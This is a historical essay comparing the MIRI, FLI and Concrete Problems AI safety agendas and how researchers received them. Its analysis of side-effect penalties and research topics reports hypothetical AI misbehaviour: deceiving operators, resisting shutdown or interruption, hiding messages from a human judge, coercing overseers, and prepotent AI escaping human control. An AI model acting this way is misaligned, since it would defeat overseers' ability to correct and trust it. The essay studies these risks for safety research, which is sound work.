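| Weight λ | Through the vase (10 − 2λ) | Around the vase (8 − λ) | Standing still | What the robot does |
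|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Goes around |
| 10 | −10 | −2 | 0 | Stands still |

The penalty changes the robot's route when λ is more than 2, because one unit of damage then outweighs the detour. If λ is more than 8, even the careful route is no longer worth taking, and the robot leaves the box where it is. With a weight between 2 and 8, the robot protects the vase even though the designer told it nothing about vases.

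This depends on how the designer measures change. If the measure is based on weight, a light vase might count as only 0.1 units against one unit for the box. Going around the vase would then score better than breaking it only if λ were more than 20, but the robot stands still instead of delivering boxes once λ is above about 9. Below that it breaks the vase, so no value of λ makes it behave well.

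The designer also has to decide what to compare the room with. The simplest choice is its initial state, which makes the change *d(sₜ, s₀)*, the distance between the room's current state and its initial one. Suppose the weight is 4, and someone opens a window while the robot is working. The open window adds one unit of difference from the initial state, so the robot loses 4 points as long as it stays open. Shutting it takes a little time and loses the robot 1 point, so the robot shuts it. It would do the same each time anyone opened the window, and would have a similar reason to resist many other things people do in the room.

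It is better to compare the room, *sₜ*, with how it would have been at the same moment if the robot had done nothing, *sₜ⁰*. The change is then *d(sₜ, sₜ⁰)*. The open window no longer counts against the robot, because it would have been open anyway, but shutting it now does.

| What the robot does, at λ = 4 | Compared with the initial state | Compared with inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Goes around the vase and leaves the window open | 8 − 8 = 0 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
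| Goes around the vase and shuts the window | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 − 8 = −1 |

The new comparison still protects the vase, which would have been intact if the robot had done nothing. But inaction can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops while holding a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the robot with a cautious way of working that people already know is safe, and improving from there. The designer would still have to make some arbitrary choices, such as whether to describe a spinning fan as a constant feature of the room or as something that never stops changing.

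"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising a robot's power to cause change, so that it would avoid taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water. An existing measure called empowerment comes close to this by measuring how much information an agent's choices can carry about what happens next. But a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because it offers only two choices. An agent penalised for empowerment might also break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

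MIRI's questions about low impact also apply to the comparison with inaction. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent's behaviour affects its programmers, who then affect the world in chaotic ways. A robot that delays someone by a minute changes that person's whole afternoon, and by the end of the week the room could differ in many details from how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. An experimenter with one simulated room can ignore these effects, but they are much harder to ignore when a system works among people for years, and neither group knew how to count them.

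Amodei and colleagues proposed a modest experiment rather than a full solution. In a simulated room, an agent would have to move a block past a set of vases, which are in new places each time so that it can't memorise their positions. The experiment would test whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to. They also hoped that an agent could learn a penalty for side effects from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs but the same reason to avoid knocking over furniture.

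### MIRI's theory in academic terms

FLI also took up several of MIRI's more abstract topics, which have no obvious connection to robots. Russell and colleagues describe them as open problems in "the foundations of reasoning and decision". The first is reasoning with limited computing resources "à la Horvitz and Russell", a reference to work from 1987 and 1995. The second is agents whose behaviour is correlated with that of other agents, where they cite game theorists alongside MIRI. The other two are how an agent should reason when it is part of its own environment, and how to reason about the logical consequences of one's beliefs. Readers of the MIRI agenda would recognise decision theory, realistic world-models and logical uncertainty, while other readers would see a research programme that Eric Horvitz, a former president of AAAI, had helped to start in the 1980s.

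"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treats self-modifying agents as a verification problem, and discusses whether methods that work for an ordinary program could also work for one that rewrites itself many times. It describes the Löbian obstacle in one sentence, without naming it, as a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The papers by I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge that introduced many people to the idea of runaway self-improvement appear only as references.

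FLI openly cites at least six of MIRI's technical reports, including the agenda itself. MIRI's agenda also drew on academic work. Soares and Fallenstein trace logical uncertainty back to papers from 1955 and 1964, and they cite Russell on the connection between logic and probability. But they gave many of their problems new names, such as "Vingean reflection" and "naturalized induction", and presented them as steps towards an aligned superintelligence. A logician who doubted that anyone would build a superintelligence might conclude that the problems weren't worth solving, whereas Russell and colleagues gave a reason to care that didn't depend on predicting superintelligence.

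FLI's description is less precise as a result. MIRI explains why one agent might need to trust another's reasoning and what prevents that trust. FLI says only that there is a difficulty and that nobody yet knows whether other methods of verification share it, so its readers would have to follow the references to find a problem they could work on.

One of these topics, counterfactual reasoning, also appears in Concrete Problems in a barely recognisable form. Amodei and colleagues recommend asking what would have happened if the world had been different, as a way to think about data unlike the data a system was trained on. MIRI asks the same question about an agent's own choices, and illustrates it with an agent that plays against its exact copy. Amodei and colleagues had in mind statistical methods that researchers had already applied to online advertising. They were excited by recent progress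 and wanted to extend the methods to more complicated data, whereas Soares and Fallenstein thought even the basic theory was unsatisfactory.

### Problems on only one list

Many problems discussed by one group were mentioned only briefly by the other, or not at all. The table lists a problem under one group if only that group developed it as a subject for research.

| Problem | Developed by | Closest point in the other two texts |
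|---|---|---|
| Whether a ban on autonomous weapons could define autonomy | FLI | Concrete Problems lists misuse of AI as a related topic; MIRI uses a military drone as an example of verification |
| Which jobs machines will take over, and who will gain | FLI | Concrete Problems names economic consequences as a related topic |
| Who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone | FLI | No close counterpart |
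| What probabilities to give to unproved mathematical sentences | MIRI | FLI mentions uncertainty about the consequences of beliefs |
| How to act when unsure what is morally right | MIRI | FLI asks how a car should weigh possible injury against certain damage to property |
| How an agent can experiment without causing a disaster | Concrete Problems | No close counterpart |
| How an agent can learn when it rarely sees its reward | Concrete Problems | FLI wants people to spend their judgement on the most valuable decisions |

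Safe exploration looks like a different problem to readers with different working methods. A reinforcement-learning agent has to try actions whose results it can't predict, so anyone who trains one on a real machine soon has to think about accidents during training. MIRI's theorists usually began with an agent that already reasoned well and asked whether they could trust it, so for them the dangerous period came later.

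The gaps in Concrete Problems are partly deliberate. The paper leaves topics such as privacy and misuse to a short list near the end and proposes no experiments on them. MIRI similarly sets most ethical questions aside, remarking that the designers of such systems will have a responsibility of unprecedented scale.

### Where each text puts superintelligence

MIRI introduces superintelligence in the first paragraph of its agenda, arguing that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence and that, if progress continues, machines will eventually surpass humans in general reasoning. MIRI adds in the next paragraph that most goals would give such a machine reasons to take resources from people and deceive its operators. The rest of the agenda responds to this danger, so someone who rejects the opening has little reason to read on.

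Russell and colleagues wait until the second half of their paper to discuss superintelligent machines. There they compare the research to home insurance, so readers can support it without expecting anyone to build such a machine. Even there, they usually write of "very general and capable" systems and use the word "superintelligent" only at the end of the discussion of control. A sceptical reader could agree with nearly everything before that point and stop reading there.

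In the introduction to Concrete Problems, Amodei and colleagues set aside superintelligent agents as unnecessary to their argument and likely to make it too speculative. Their survey of related work lists MIRI and FHI, which do discuss such agents, under the heading "Futurist Community". They credit MIRI with studying some of the same issues, including agents that tamper with their own rewards, but "at a more philosophical level". They list FLI's letter and priorities under a different heading, as calls for safety work from within the research community.

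The label "futurist" fits MIRI's subject better than its methods, since most of its agenda is about logic and probability. The label also made MIRI seem more distant than it was from Amodei and colleagues, who thank Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, for helpful discussions. But machine-learning researchers who had dismissed MIRI could read it as a sign that the paper came from peers who had found a more practical way to work on safety.

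### The case for leaving it out

The vase example supports the decision to leave superintelligence out of the argument. The robot breaks the vase because its objective doesn't mention the vase, and this is true however intelligent the robot is. Adding a superintelligence would give readers one more thing to dispute without making the conclusion more certain.

An agenda that left out superintelligence could avoid plenty of resistance. The researchers Conn watched at the White House symposia "definitely didn't want to think about superintelligence". She also recalled that Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn thought this was a strange reason to wait, since overpopulation is already a problem on Earth and a solution found here would help later. Her argument for working on the present form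 of a problem suits Concrete Problems well, but it gives less support to MIRI's agenda, whose problems had no obvious present form.

Conn worked for FLI, so she was not a neutral observer, but Seth Baum, who had attended one of the symposia, had a similar impression. He thought many AI researchers did care about the effects of their work and were "just not sure about this superintelligence thing", which seemed remote and a little odd. He recalled that when he was an engineer, colleagues listened politely to his concerns about social impacts and then told him to get back to work. Such colleagues might have listened longer if they had seen safety as part of their job.

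Amodei told Baum that little was lost. He thought the scenarios Bostrom describes are what happens when problems such as side effects and reward hacking occur in a system more powerful than people, so working on those problems in the right way would also help with the extreme cases. He said the press had responded well, with headlines about Google getting practical, and that people worried about long-term risks had been fairly positive too. Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper, but Oren Etzioni's praise supports his account.

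### The case for naming it

The weak point is the phrase "in the right way", because a method can solve the problem in today's systems and fail in stronger ones. The robot with the vase has only three options and can't search for others. A much more capable agent would look for actions that cause great harm but that its designer's measure of change counts as small, which is reward hacking applied to the penalty. An experimenter who tested the penalty only on weak agents might never see this and might reasonably declare the problem solved. Readers who know that the solution must eventually withstand a very capable agent are more likely to test for this failure.

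In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) warn that safety techniques which work now but fail in more powerful systems could create a false sense of security. Critch, at Berkeley, and Krueger, at the Mila institute in Montreal, also addressed AI researchers, but they wrote openly about human extinction. They examine 29 research directions and explain how each might reduce the risk and how it might do harm.

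They thought the technical literature had neglected existential risk, the danger that humanity could be wiped out. They compare their work with earlier agendas and find no direct discussion of this risk in the MIRI agenda, the FLI priorities or Concrete Problems. This seems too strict for MIRI, whose warning about machines that take resources from humanity implies the risk clearly enough, and they acknowledge that Soares and Fallenstein had similar concerns. But none of the three groups explained plainly how AI might lead to human extinction, so MIRI was closer to the others on this question than its opening paragraph suggests.

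Critch and Krueger offer several reasons for the silence about extinction. One, for which they cite Concrete Problems, is that most work relevant to extinction also helps with smaller dangers, so authors use those dangers to explain the work concretely. Another is that the idea of AI causing extinction first became popular through science fiction, which deterred some academics. They add that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do.

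The three earlier groups mostly imagined one machine and the people responsible for it. Naming the danger led Critch and Krueger to also ask what happens when many people and many machines interact, as in the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in prices. One of their scenarios involves companies that have no human staff and trade mainly with one another. If such companies could supply all their own raw materials, people would lose their economic influence over them, and pollution or the use of resources might eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. No single developer would have built the system responsible, so it would be hard to arrive at this scenario by asking how a cleaning robot's objective might go wrong.

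Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid relying on superintelligence. They instead define "prepotent" AI as AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. Such a system wouldn't have to be better than people at everything. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by multiplying faster than the immune system can respond, and a machine might need only one comparable advantage. Critch and Krueger thus separate the danger of catastrophe from the forecast of superhuman minds. In 2016 authors usually presented the two together, so a sceptic could dismiss the danger along with the forecast.

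Amodei and colleagues might still have lost readers if they had done the same. Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for researchers who already had some interest in existential safety, and said that they weren't trying to convince anyone else that the risk was real, so they didn't have to win over the people Conn had watched at the White House symposia. They also wrote after four more years of public discussion.

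Their analysis of how discussion goes wrong partly supports both sides. They warn that too many unreasonable alarms could make the subject seem counterproductive, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues feared from extreme scenarios. But they also cite evidence that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and they want to know whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying what they think. Amodei said in an interview that he thought people might eventually face the extreme scenarios. In Concrete Problems, he and his co-authors said only that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge" and that it would be prudent to prepare.

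## Did the readers or the authors' beliefs shape the lists?

Amodei was more open in an interview than in Concrete Problems, which suggests that the paper's readers affected what its authors were willing to discuss, though less clearly which problems they listed. The best evidence comes from people who wrote about AI safety more than once. Some kept their topics and changed their wording, while others changed both. Overall, the authors seem to have adapted their wording to their readers and chosen their topics based on the kind of machine they had in mind.

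### Three explanations for each list

The intended readers may have shaped the lists. So may the authors' beliefs about whether one project or a whole industry would build advanced AI, and their separate beliefs about whether such systems would need new theory or grow out of existing methods. The authors' skills may also have played a part, since people tend to list problems they know how to work on.

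| List | Readers | Beliefs about AI | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agenda | A few mathematically trained researchers can work on logic and decision theory | One project may build the decisive system, and present systems are too far from it to be worth studying | Soares and Fallenstein already worked on logic and decision theory |
| FLI priorities | Professors in many fields each need a topic of their own | Nobody knows which dangers will matter most | Russell had helped develop inverse reinforcement learning, and specialists in several fields commented on the draft |
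| Concrete Problems | People who train models need experiments | Advanced systems will have the faults of present ones on a larger scale | Most of the authors worked in machine learning |

All three explanations fit every list reasonably well, because the factors behind them usually occur together. A logician is more likely than an engineer to think that AI lacks a theory, and will find it easier to write for other logicians. To separate the explanations, we need cases where one factor changed and the others stayed the same.

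The FLI priorities offer only a weak test of this kind, and MIRI's texts are more useful. When FLI began writing for grant applicants instead of signatories, it kept most of its topics and added narrower questions. But its research survey thanks Dewey, Russell and Tegmark for the earlier document as if they were outside contributors, so the authors had probably changed along with the readers.

### One agenda in two versions

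Soares and Fallenstein wrote both versions of the MIRI agenda. The table compares the main passages that differ.

| Passage | December 2014 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" | "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" |
| Opening forecast | "Barring catastrophe, it seems clear" that AI will reach human level, and superintelligence will probably follow | If progress continues "unabated", AI will exceed people in general reasoning; no forecast of superintelligence |
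| Why machines might take resources from people | "Can't we share? Likely not" | Machines would not automatically acquire a human sense of fairness or compassion |
| What happens if capability comes before theory | Teams may have incentives to "cut corners or take risks" | People may build powerful systems long before they have the tools to use them safely |
| Intelligence explosion | Main text | Footnote |
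| Reasons for choosing these topics | Page 10 | Page 2 |
| Why not wait | Waiting looks like "a cognitive bias" | Early work may prove irrelevant, but making no preparations is riskier |

Most of these changes would help with AI researchers who had never heard of MIRI. The teams that might cut corners were teams of AI researchers, and the new wording describes the problem as a shortage of tools instead of anyone's conduct. "Cognitive bias" was a common diagnosis on LessWrong, but a professor who thought the work premature might be offended by it. Moving the selection tests also helps readers new to the subject, who will want to know what decision theory has to do with safety before reading several pages of it.

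The argument changed less than the tone. The first version was less absolute than it sounds, because it already included the condition "barring catastrophe". Soares and Fallenstein kept the most alarming sentence in the introduction, about machines with reasons to deceive their operators. They also added a footnote saying they would not want to benefit people at the expense of sentient animals or machines, which was unlikely to reassure a sceptical engineer.

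The revised version has the same six research topics and, under them, the same fourteen technical problems and one philosophical problem, in the same order. If the authors did rewrite the agenda for a wider readership, they saw no need to propose different research.

MIRI may not have rewritten the agenda to calm sceptics. It chose the new title to distinguish this agenda from its machine-learning one. Both concern machines smarter than people, so the old title would have suited either, which is enough to explain why MIRI dropped "Superintelligence". MIRI seems to have given no reason for the other changes. The revised report is undated, but its references still list Armstrong's paper for a 2015 workshop as forthcoming, while the book version cites a workshop held in July 2016. MIRI therefore probably rewrote the report before the middle of 2016, although authors often forget to update their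 references.

The book's readers were also unlikely to be sceptical. Springer published the agenda in an anthology, *The Technological Singularity*, whose buyers would not have been put off by the word "superintelligence". The abstract does address AI scientists, and it describes the work in language close to FLI's. For example, it explains the study of highly reliable agents as "how to ensure that we built the right system", which is almost FLI's definition of validity. But the December 2014 notice on the Effective Altruism Forum had already listed AI scientists among the readers, so the authors may have had the same audience in mind all along and simply learned how to write for it.

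MIRI also had a practical reason to keep its topics. Six of the eight papers that set out its agenda introduced the topics one by one, and a new list would have made much of that work useless. Soares announced the last of the eight in *MIRI's technical agenda*, a LessWrong post of February 2015. The same post shows that MIRI gave beginners and experts different documents about the same problems. It had a research guide for people "starting from scratch", which Soares had just revised to match the agenda, and an annotated bibliography for people who already had the background.

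The authors changed their wording a good deal between the two versions without changing their topics, but we can't tell from this what they would have listed if they had started with other readers in mind.

### The same readers with different beliefs

In nearly the opposite case, a commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* addressed the same people as Soares did there, but wanted a very different list. The commenter wrote that MIRI's priorities "only really make sense" in a future with a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from ordinary AI to AI far beyond human ability.

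The commenter expected slower progress, through systems that accumulate learned rules of thumb as the brain does, and thought people would have some warning before such a system learned to deceive anyone. The commenter therefore had two other priorities. One was containment, which meant keeping the system off the internet and leaving out abilities it didn't need, such as a detailed understanding of people. The other was research into how a humanlike machine would form its concepts. The commenter argued that people rarely compare each possible action with their moral principles, because unacceptable actions mostly don't occur to them. A machine that formed concepts in a similar way might be easier to teach. The commenter wished MIRI would spend at least half its money on such research.

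Another participant agreed that containment could keep a single system safe but doubted that this would help much, because owners would have strong reasons to give their systems more freedom. Trading programs already acted within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade, and an owner who kept a system locked up would lose to one who didn't. So containment looks like a better research topic to someone who imagines one careful project than to someone who imagines many competing owners.

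The readers were the same, so a difference in audience can't explain why these people wanted different research. Their beliefs about AI are the obvious explanation, though their skills may have contributed. The commenter who favoured containment was apparently a software engineer in industry and may have found it natural to put a machine in a secure box, whereas Soares, a theorist, may have been inclined to ask what the machine would have to prove.

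### MIRI writes a second list

MIRI did change its list in July 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas that deal with two difficulties: specifying the right kind of objective, and avoiding harm even when the objective doesn't quite match what the designer intended.

Jessica Taylor, who led the work, explained it to a general audience at the EA Global conference that year. In the written version, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), her premise is that future general AI may plausibly "share many qualities in common with present-day machine learning systems". The table lists each of her examples with the closest problem in the older agenda.

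| Research area | Example | Nearest problem in the older agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Informed oversight | A system that writes stories for a human judge copies one, or hides a message in it | No close counterpart |
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs has to label a wild cat | Ambiguity identification |
| Robust human imitation | One system imitates human drawings while another tries to detect the imitations | Operator modelling, loosely |
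| Generalizable environmental goals | A sandwich-making robot takes the button that gives it reward and presses it | Ontology identification |
| Impact measures | A robot's plan for making a sandwich has large effects on everything else | Domesticity |
| Mild optimization | A robot with a 99.9 percent chance of making the sandwich tries to raise it by stopping people from switching it off | No close counterpart |
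| Averting instrumental incentives | A system seeks money or computing power, which help with almost any goal | Corrigibility |
| Conservative concepts | A system makes something that technically counts as a sandwich but is toxic | No close counterpart |

Five of the new agenda's eight areas continue earlier work, so it was partly a new selection from the old list. In its strategy update, MIRI (2016) said the new agenda was mainly about error tolerance and value specification, two of the original six topics. None of the eight areas continues the work on decision theory, logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection, which were the topics furthest from machine learning and the ones MIRI had worked on most. Bensinger, who wrote for MIRI's blog, reported that its research until then had focused on a formal account of ideal reasoning for agents that are part of their own environment.

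### What the new agenda required of its readers

Taylor worked through one area in detail, the identification of ambiguous cases. Her starting point was an existing method called "Knows What It Knows" learning, which treats the task as a game. The learner has a set of candidate rules, and one of them is correct. For each new picture, the learner can do one of two things:

1. It can estimate the probability *y* that a person would call the picture a cat. If its estimate *ŷ* is off by more than a fixed margin, so that |*ŷ* − *y*| > ε, it loses the game.
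2. It can report that the case is ambiguous, and a person then supplies a label.

The learner has to avoid losing without asking for help too often, so it asks only when the rules that have worked so far disagree about the new picture.

Suppose three rules fit all the training pictures: only house cats are cats, every member of the cat family is a cat, or any animal that climbs trees is a cat. The learner sees a picture of a leopard. The rules disagree, so the learner asks a person, who says it is a cat, which eliminates the first rule. The learner then sees a squirrel, and the two remaining rules disagree. The person says it isn't a cat, which leaves only the correct rule. When answers are certain, as they are here, every question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with *n* rules needs at most *n* − 1 questions.

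The guarantee holds only if the correct rule is in the set. If the person also counts cartoon cats as cats, all three rules give the same wrong answer, so the learner does not ask. Taylor considered this a serious weakness, since no realistic system can include a complete description of the world among its candidates. The method also works only for very simple sets of rules.

Her own approach was to let the system begin with mistaken beliefs, as long as they weren't too mistaken. Let *P(f)* be the probability that an ideal observer would give to a rule *f* before seeing any data, and *Q(f)* the probability that the system gives it. Taylor assumed that

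*Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k*

for every rule and some fixed number *k*. If *k* is 20 and the ideal observer would give a rule a probability of 40 percent, the system must give it at least 2 percent. It may badly underrate the truth but can't rule it out. Taylor reported early results in which a system with this property performed fairly well and avoided catastrophic mistakes in some settings.

Amodei and colleagues had asked much the same question a month earlier, using the example of a speech recogniser. Both groups imagined machines much like existing ones and chose overlapping problems, but they wanted different kinds of work from their readers. Amodei's readers were to run an experiment, while Taylor's had to find an assumption weak enough to be realistic and strong enough to support a proof.

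The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups were in contact and their approaches were only partly independent. Taylor had discussed Concrete Problems with its authors, and MIRI took the idea of informed oversight from Christiano, one of the six. MIRI hoped that research agendas with different points of view would be less likely to miss something important, and that agreement between "relatively independent approaches" would be a sign of being on the right track.

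### A new belief, new readers or new staff

The authors' beliefs are the most natural explanation for MIRI's second list. In December 2014 Soares told a LessWrong commenter that general intelligence would take more than "deeper neural networks", but Taylor assumed that researchers would probably still be relying heavily on something like deep learning. On its page for the older agenda, MIRI says that smarter-than-human machines may be "many decades away" and that it studies basic theory because their design is unknown. Taylor assumed that general AI would arrive relatively soon, perhaps within a couple of decades. If it is that close, there is less time to develop a theory and more reason to study existing systems.

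But these were working assumptions, and Taylor said she wasn't confident that all of them were true. She thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. In her notes, she even offered people who rejected the assumptions reasons to do the work. Someone who expected general AI to look quite different might still work on its machine-learning parts because they were easier to study now, and someone who expected it late might prepare for an early arrival because that would be more urgent. MIRI (2016) also kept half its research team on the older agenda. The organisation was apparently preparing for a second possibility more than changing its mind.

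Taylor wanted to build an AI that carries out a large but definite task, such as curing cancer or building a million houses. She hoped it could do enough to prevent global catastrophes that people could then develop more ambitious systems with less hurry. This is close to the older single-project picture, although she also wanted the safe system to need little more computing power than its competitors. Since that picture stayed much the same while the topics changed, MIRI's choice of topics probably depended more on what it thought the machine would be made of than on how many groups would build one.

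The new readers explain less about the lists than the authors' beliefs do. MIRI did want to interest the machine-learning community, and its announcement, *New paper* (2016), describes an attempt to highlight machine-learning topics that looked tractable. But when Taylor invited people to get in touch, she asked for a solid background in mathematics or computer science and did not mention experience in training models, so someone qualified to work on the older agenda could have applied. If MIRI had designed its list mainly for machine-learning practitioners, it would presumably have included more computational work.

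Staffing may be the strongest alternative to belief as an explanation for the lists. The strategy update assigned Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey to the new machine-learning agenda, while at least six other people continued with the theory. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a page on a personal wiki, MIRI cancelled the machine-learning agenda when Taylor and LaVictoire left. If that is right, the agenda depended on particular people wanting to pursue it. Had the whole organisation believed in the agenda, it would have had a reason to replace them.

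Still, Yudkowsky and LaVictoire, who helped write the second list, already had experience in the kind of logic it left out. Yudkowsky had co-written the 2013 paper that introduced the Löbian obstacle, and both had co-written work on programs that cooperate by proving facts about each other. Skill therefore can't explain why these two changed subject, though it may explain why they and Taylor still looked for theorems.

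### What Christiano and Steinhardt had written and said before

Concrete Problems also drew on earlier work, and credits informal writing by Steinhardt and Christiano with inspiring some of its content. Christiano's earlier interests were much broader than the paper's scope, and some were very close to MIRI's.

In 2014 he wrote a technical report for MIRI on reasoning with limited deductive ability, which Soares and Fallenstein cite for two of their problems about the probability of mathematical sentences. He also co-authored the work on cooperating programs. In August 2014 he sketched on his blog how a machine might work out what a person would want after much more reflection. Soares and Fallenstein cite this post in the MIRI agenda's discussion of moral uncertainty, where they consider having a machine predict what its operators would conclude with more information and more time to think.

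None of these subjects became one of the five problems two years later. Christiano's readers explain this better than a lack of ability, since he plainly had the skill to write about them. Someone who trains neural networks can't run an experiment on what humanity would want on reflection, while MIRI's researchers would not have needed one. But Christiano also had five co-authors in 2016, most of them from machine learning, and a joint paper usually contains what everyone can agree on. His own view of which research was most useful may also have changed.

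Christiano's work on oversight is more revealing, because it reached two sets of readers in the same summer. In MIRI's version, which Taylor explained, crediting Christiano, the person who judges the system may be unable to understand what it has done. The system can copy a story more easily than the judge can discover the copying, since the judge may have to search a huge number of texts. Hiding a message in a text can also be far quicker than finding it, because the time needed to hide it might grow only polynomially with the text's length, while the time needed to detect it grows exponentially. A system much smarter than the judge might also manipulate or coerce them. Taylor therefore wanted systems to produce a report with each action to help the judge evaluate it.

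The part of Concrete Problems on scalable oversight is mainly about the time and effort that judging takes, and its judge can tell good work from bad. The paper warns about agents that coerce the person who rewards them, but it proposes no experiment on a judge who is being fooled. There was a good practical reason for this, since anyone could hide nine-tenths of the rewards in an Atari game in 2016, while a system able to outwit its judge would have been hard to find. So the concern was presented to both groups of readers, but experimenters were given the part they could test.

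This comparison has a weakness. Taylor was reporting Christiano's idea in her own way, so the emphasis on a judge who can't keep up may have been as much MIRI's as his.

The evidence about Steinhardt concerns presentation. In January 2014 he recommended an opening to Muehlhauser much like the one he and his co-authors gave Concrete Problems two and a half years later. This shows that he had thought about how to reach other researchers well before the paper existed, and the evidence doesn't rely on anyone's later memory. But his advice was about where to begin, and he might have chosen the same problems for MIRI's readers.

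### The evidence that would decide

Early drafts of Concrete Problems would be the most useful documents, especially any written before Olah talked to 20 colleagues at Google Brain. A draft that treated resistance to shutdown as a full problem would suggest that the authors removed it for the sake of their readers. If no draft did, they may have thought it less urgent or had no good idea for an experiment. The colleagues could say whether they objected to particular topics or only to how the authors described them.

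To explain the changes in the revised MIRI agenda, we would need to know who asked for them. Letters from the anthology's editors might show that they wanted a more academic style. Comments from AI researchers who had disliked "Can't we share?" would suggest that readers shaped the revision. A note in which Soares or Fallenstein had become less sure of an intelligence explosion would suggest that the change came from their own beliefs.

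The history of the machine-learning agenda should be easier to establish, because the main question is the order of events. If MIRI decided to study current methods and then looked for people to do it, its beliefs shaped the agenda. If Taylor and her colleagues proposed the work after they joined, MIRI may have found the agenda's premise plausible partly because capable people wanted to act on it.

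## What the intended readers did

When Concrete Problems appeared in June 2016, machine-learning researchers had had eighteen months to react to the MIRI agenda and almost as long for FLI's open letter. Most accepted by then that AI might pose the kind of danger these documents described, but few thought it was the best problem to work on.

### Opinion among machine-learning researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. *Concrete Problems* came out in the last days of the survey, so it can't have affected many answers. Some questions were about Stuart Russell's argument that people who give a highly advanced system an objective will get exactly what they ask for, which may not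 be what they want.

| Question about Russell's argument | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does it point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%, not important 19%, moderately important 31%, important 34%, among the most important in the field 5% |
| How valuable is it to work on this now, compared with other problems in the field? | Much less 22%, less 41%, equally 28%, more 7%, much more 1.4% |
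| How hard is it, compared with other problems in the field? | Much easier 7%, easier 19%, equally hard 42%, harder 23%, much harder 10% |

Seventy percent thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63 percent thought work on it less valuable than other work. Respondents probably thought the problem could wait, because on average they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Christiano and Brockman reported a similar doubt among their colleagues, about how much safety research anyone could do at the time. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because only a third considered the problem harder than usual.

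MIRI's opening argument would not have persuaded most of these readers. Half of them gave the case for an intelligence explosion no more than a 40 percent chance of being broadly correct, and only 29 percent gave it more than 60 percent.

The survey has some weaknesses. FLI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy supported it, but the invitation didn't mention the subject, so people with strong views on AI risk had no special reason to reply. Each respondent saw only some of the questions. Grace and colleagues found that people who ignored the invitation had more citations on average (about 4,500 against 2,700) and had spent longer in the field. They considered these differences small, but senior researchers choose doctoral topics and review grants, and FLI particularly needed to persuade them.

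*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) repeated the survey questions and found that 41 percent of respondents called the problem very important and 13 percent put it among the most important in the field. The combined share for the top two answers was 54 percent, up from 39 percent in 2016, even though the lower of the two had then been only "important". The share who thought the problem harder than others rose from 33 to 57 percent. Respondents still didn't generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems, so many had accepted the agendas' argument but not the conclusion it was meant to support.

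*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) offers one explanation for why practitioners "by and large ignore" alignment. It argues that the literature mixes catastrophes that a system brings about strategically with those that follow from small changes whose effects can't be foreseen. Any technology can cause the second kind, so a theory that counts both classifies every technology as unsafe and gives engineers no guidance. This is a diagnosis by critics rather than a measurement of what practitioners think, but it concerns the same chaotic effects that neither MIRI nor *Concrete Problems* had a way to count.

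In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed eight introductions to AI safety to 28 randomly selected authors from three machine-learning conferences, who rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series "More Is Different for AI" came first, an essay by John Schulman fourth, Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" fifth and a talk by Paul Christiano sixth. Ajeya Cotra's article on deep learning and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk came last. The participants complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence and more from AI researchers.

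Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano had all co-written Concrete Problems, so a machine-learning background was not enough to please these readers. Gates had found that effective altruists liked three of the items, including Christiano's talk, and those three ranked lowest. With 28 readers this is only suggestive, and Gates's own talk came second. A commenter on the study pointed out that readers can like a text without taking AI risk seriously because of it. Steinhardt's series spends little time on the risk, and an article on another subject could have ranked first.

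### Logical induction and its reviewers

MIRI needed far fewer readers, and its researchers solved problems from its list. At a 2016 conference on uncertainty in AI, Jan Leike of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) presented work with MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein that, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*, resolved a long-standing open problem in game theory. The review also describes work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on reinforcement-learning agents, which may learn that interruptions reduce their reward and begin to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong showed how people could repeatedly interrupt certain agents without the agents learning from it. Armstrong had co-written the corrigibility paper with MIRI's staff, and two founders of DeepMind publicised the result, so at least one of MIRI's topics reached an industry laboratory quickly.

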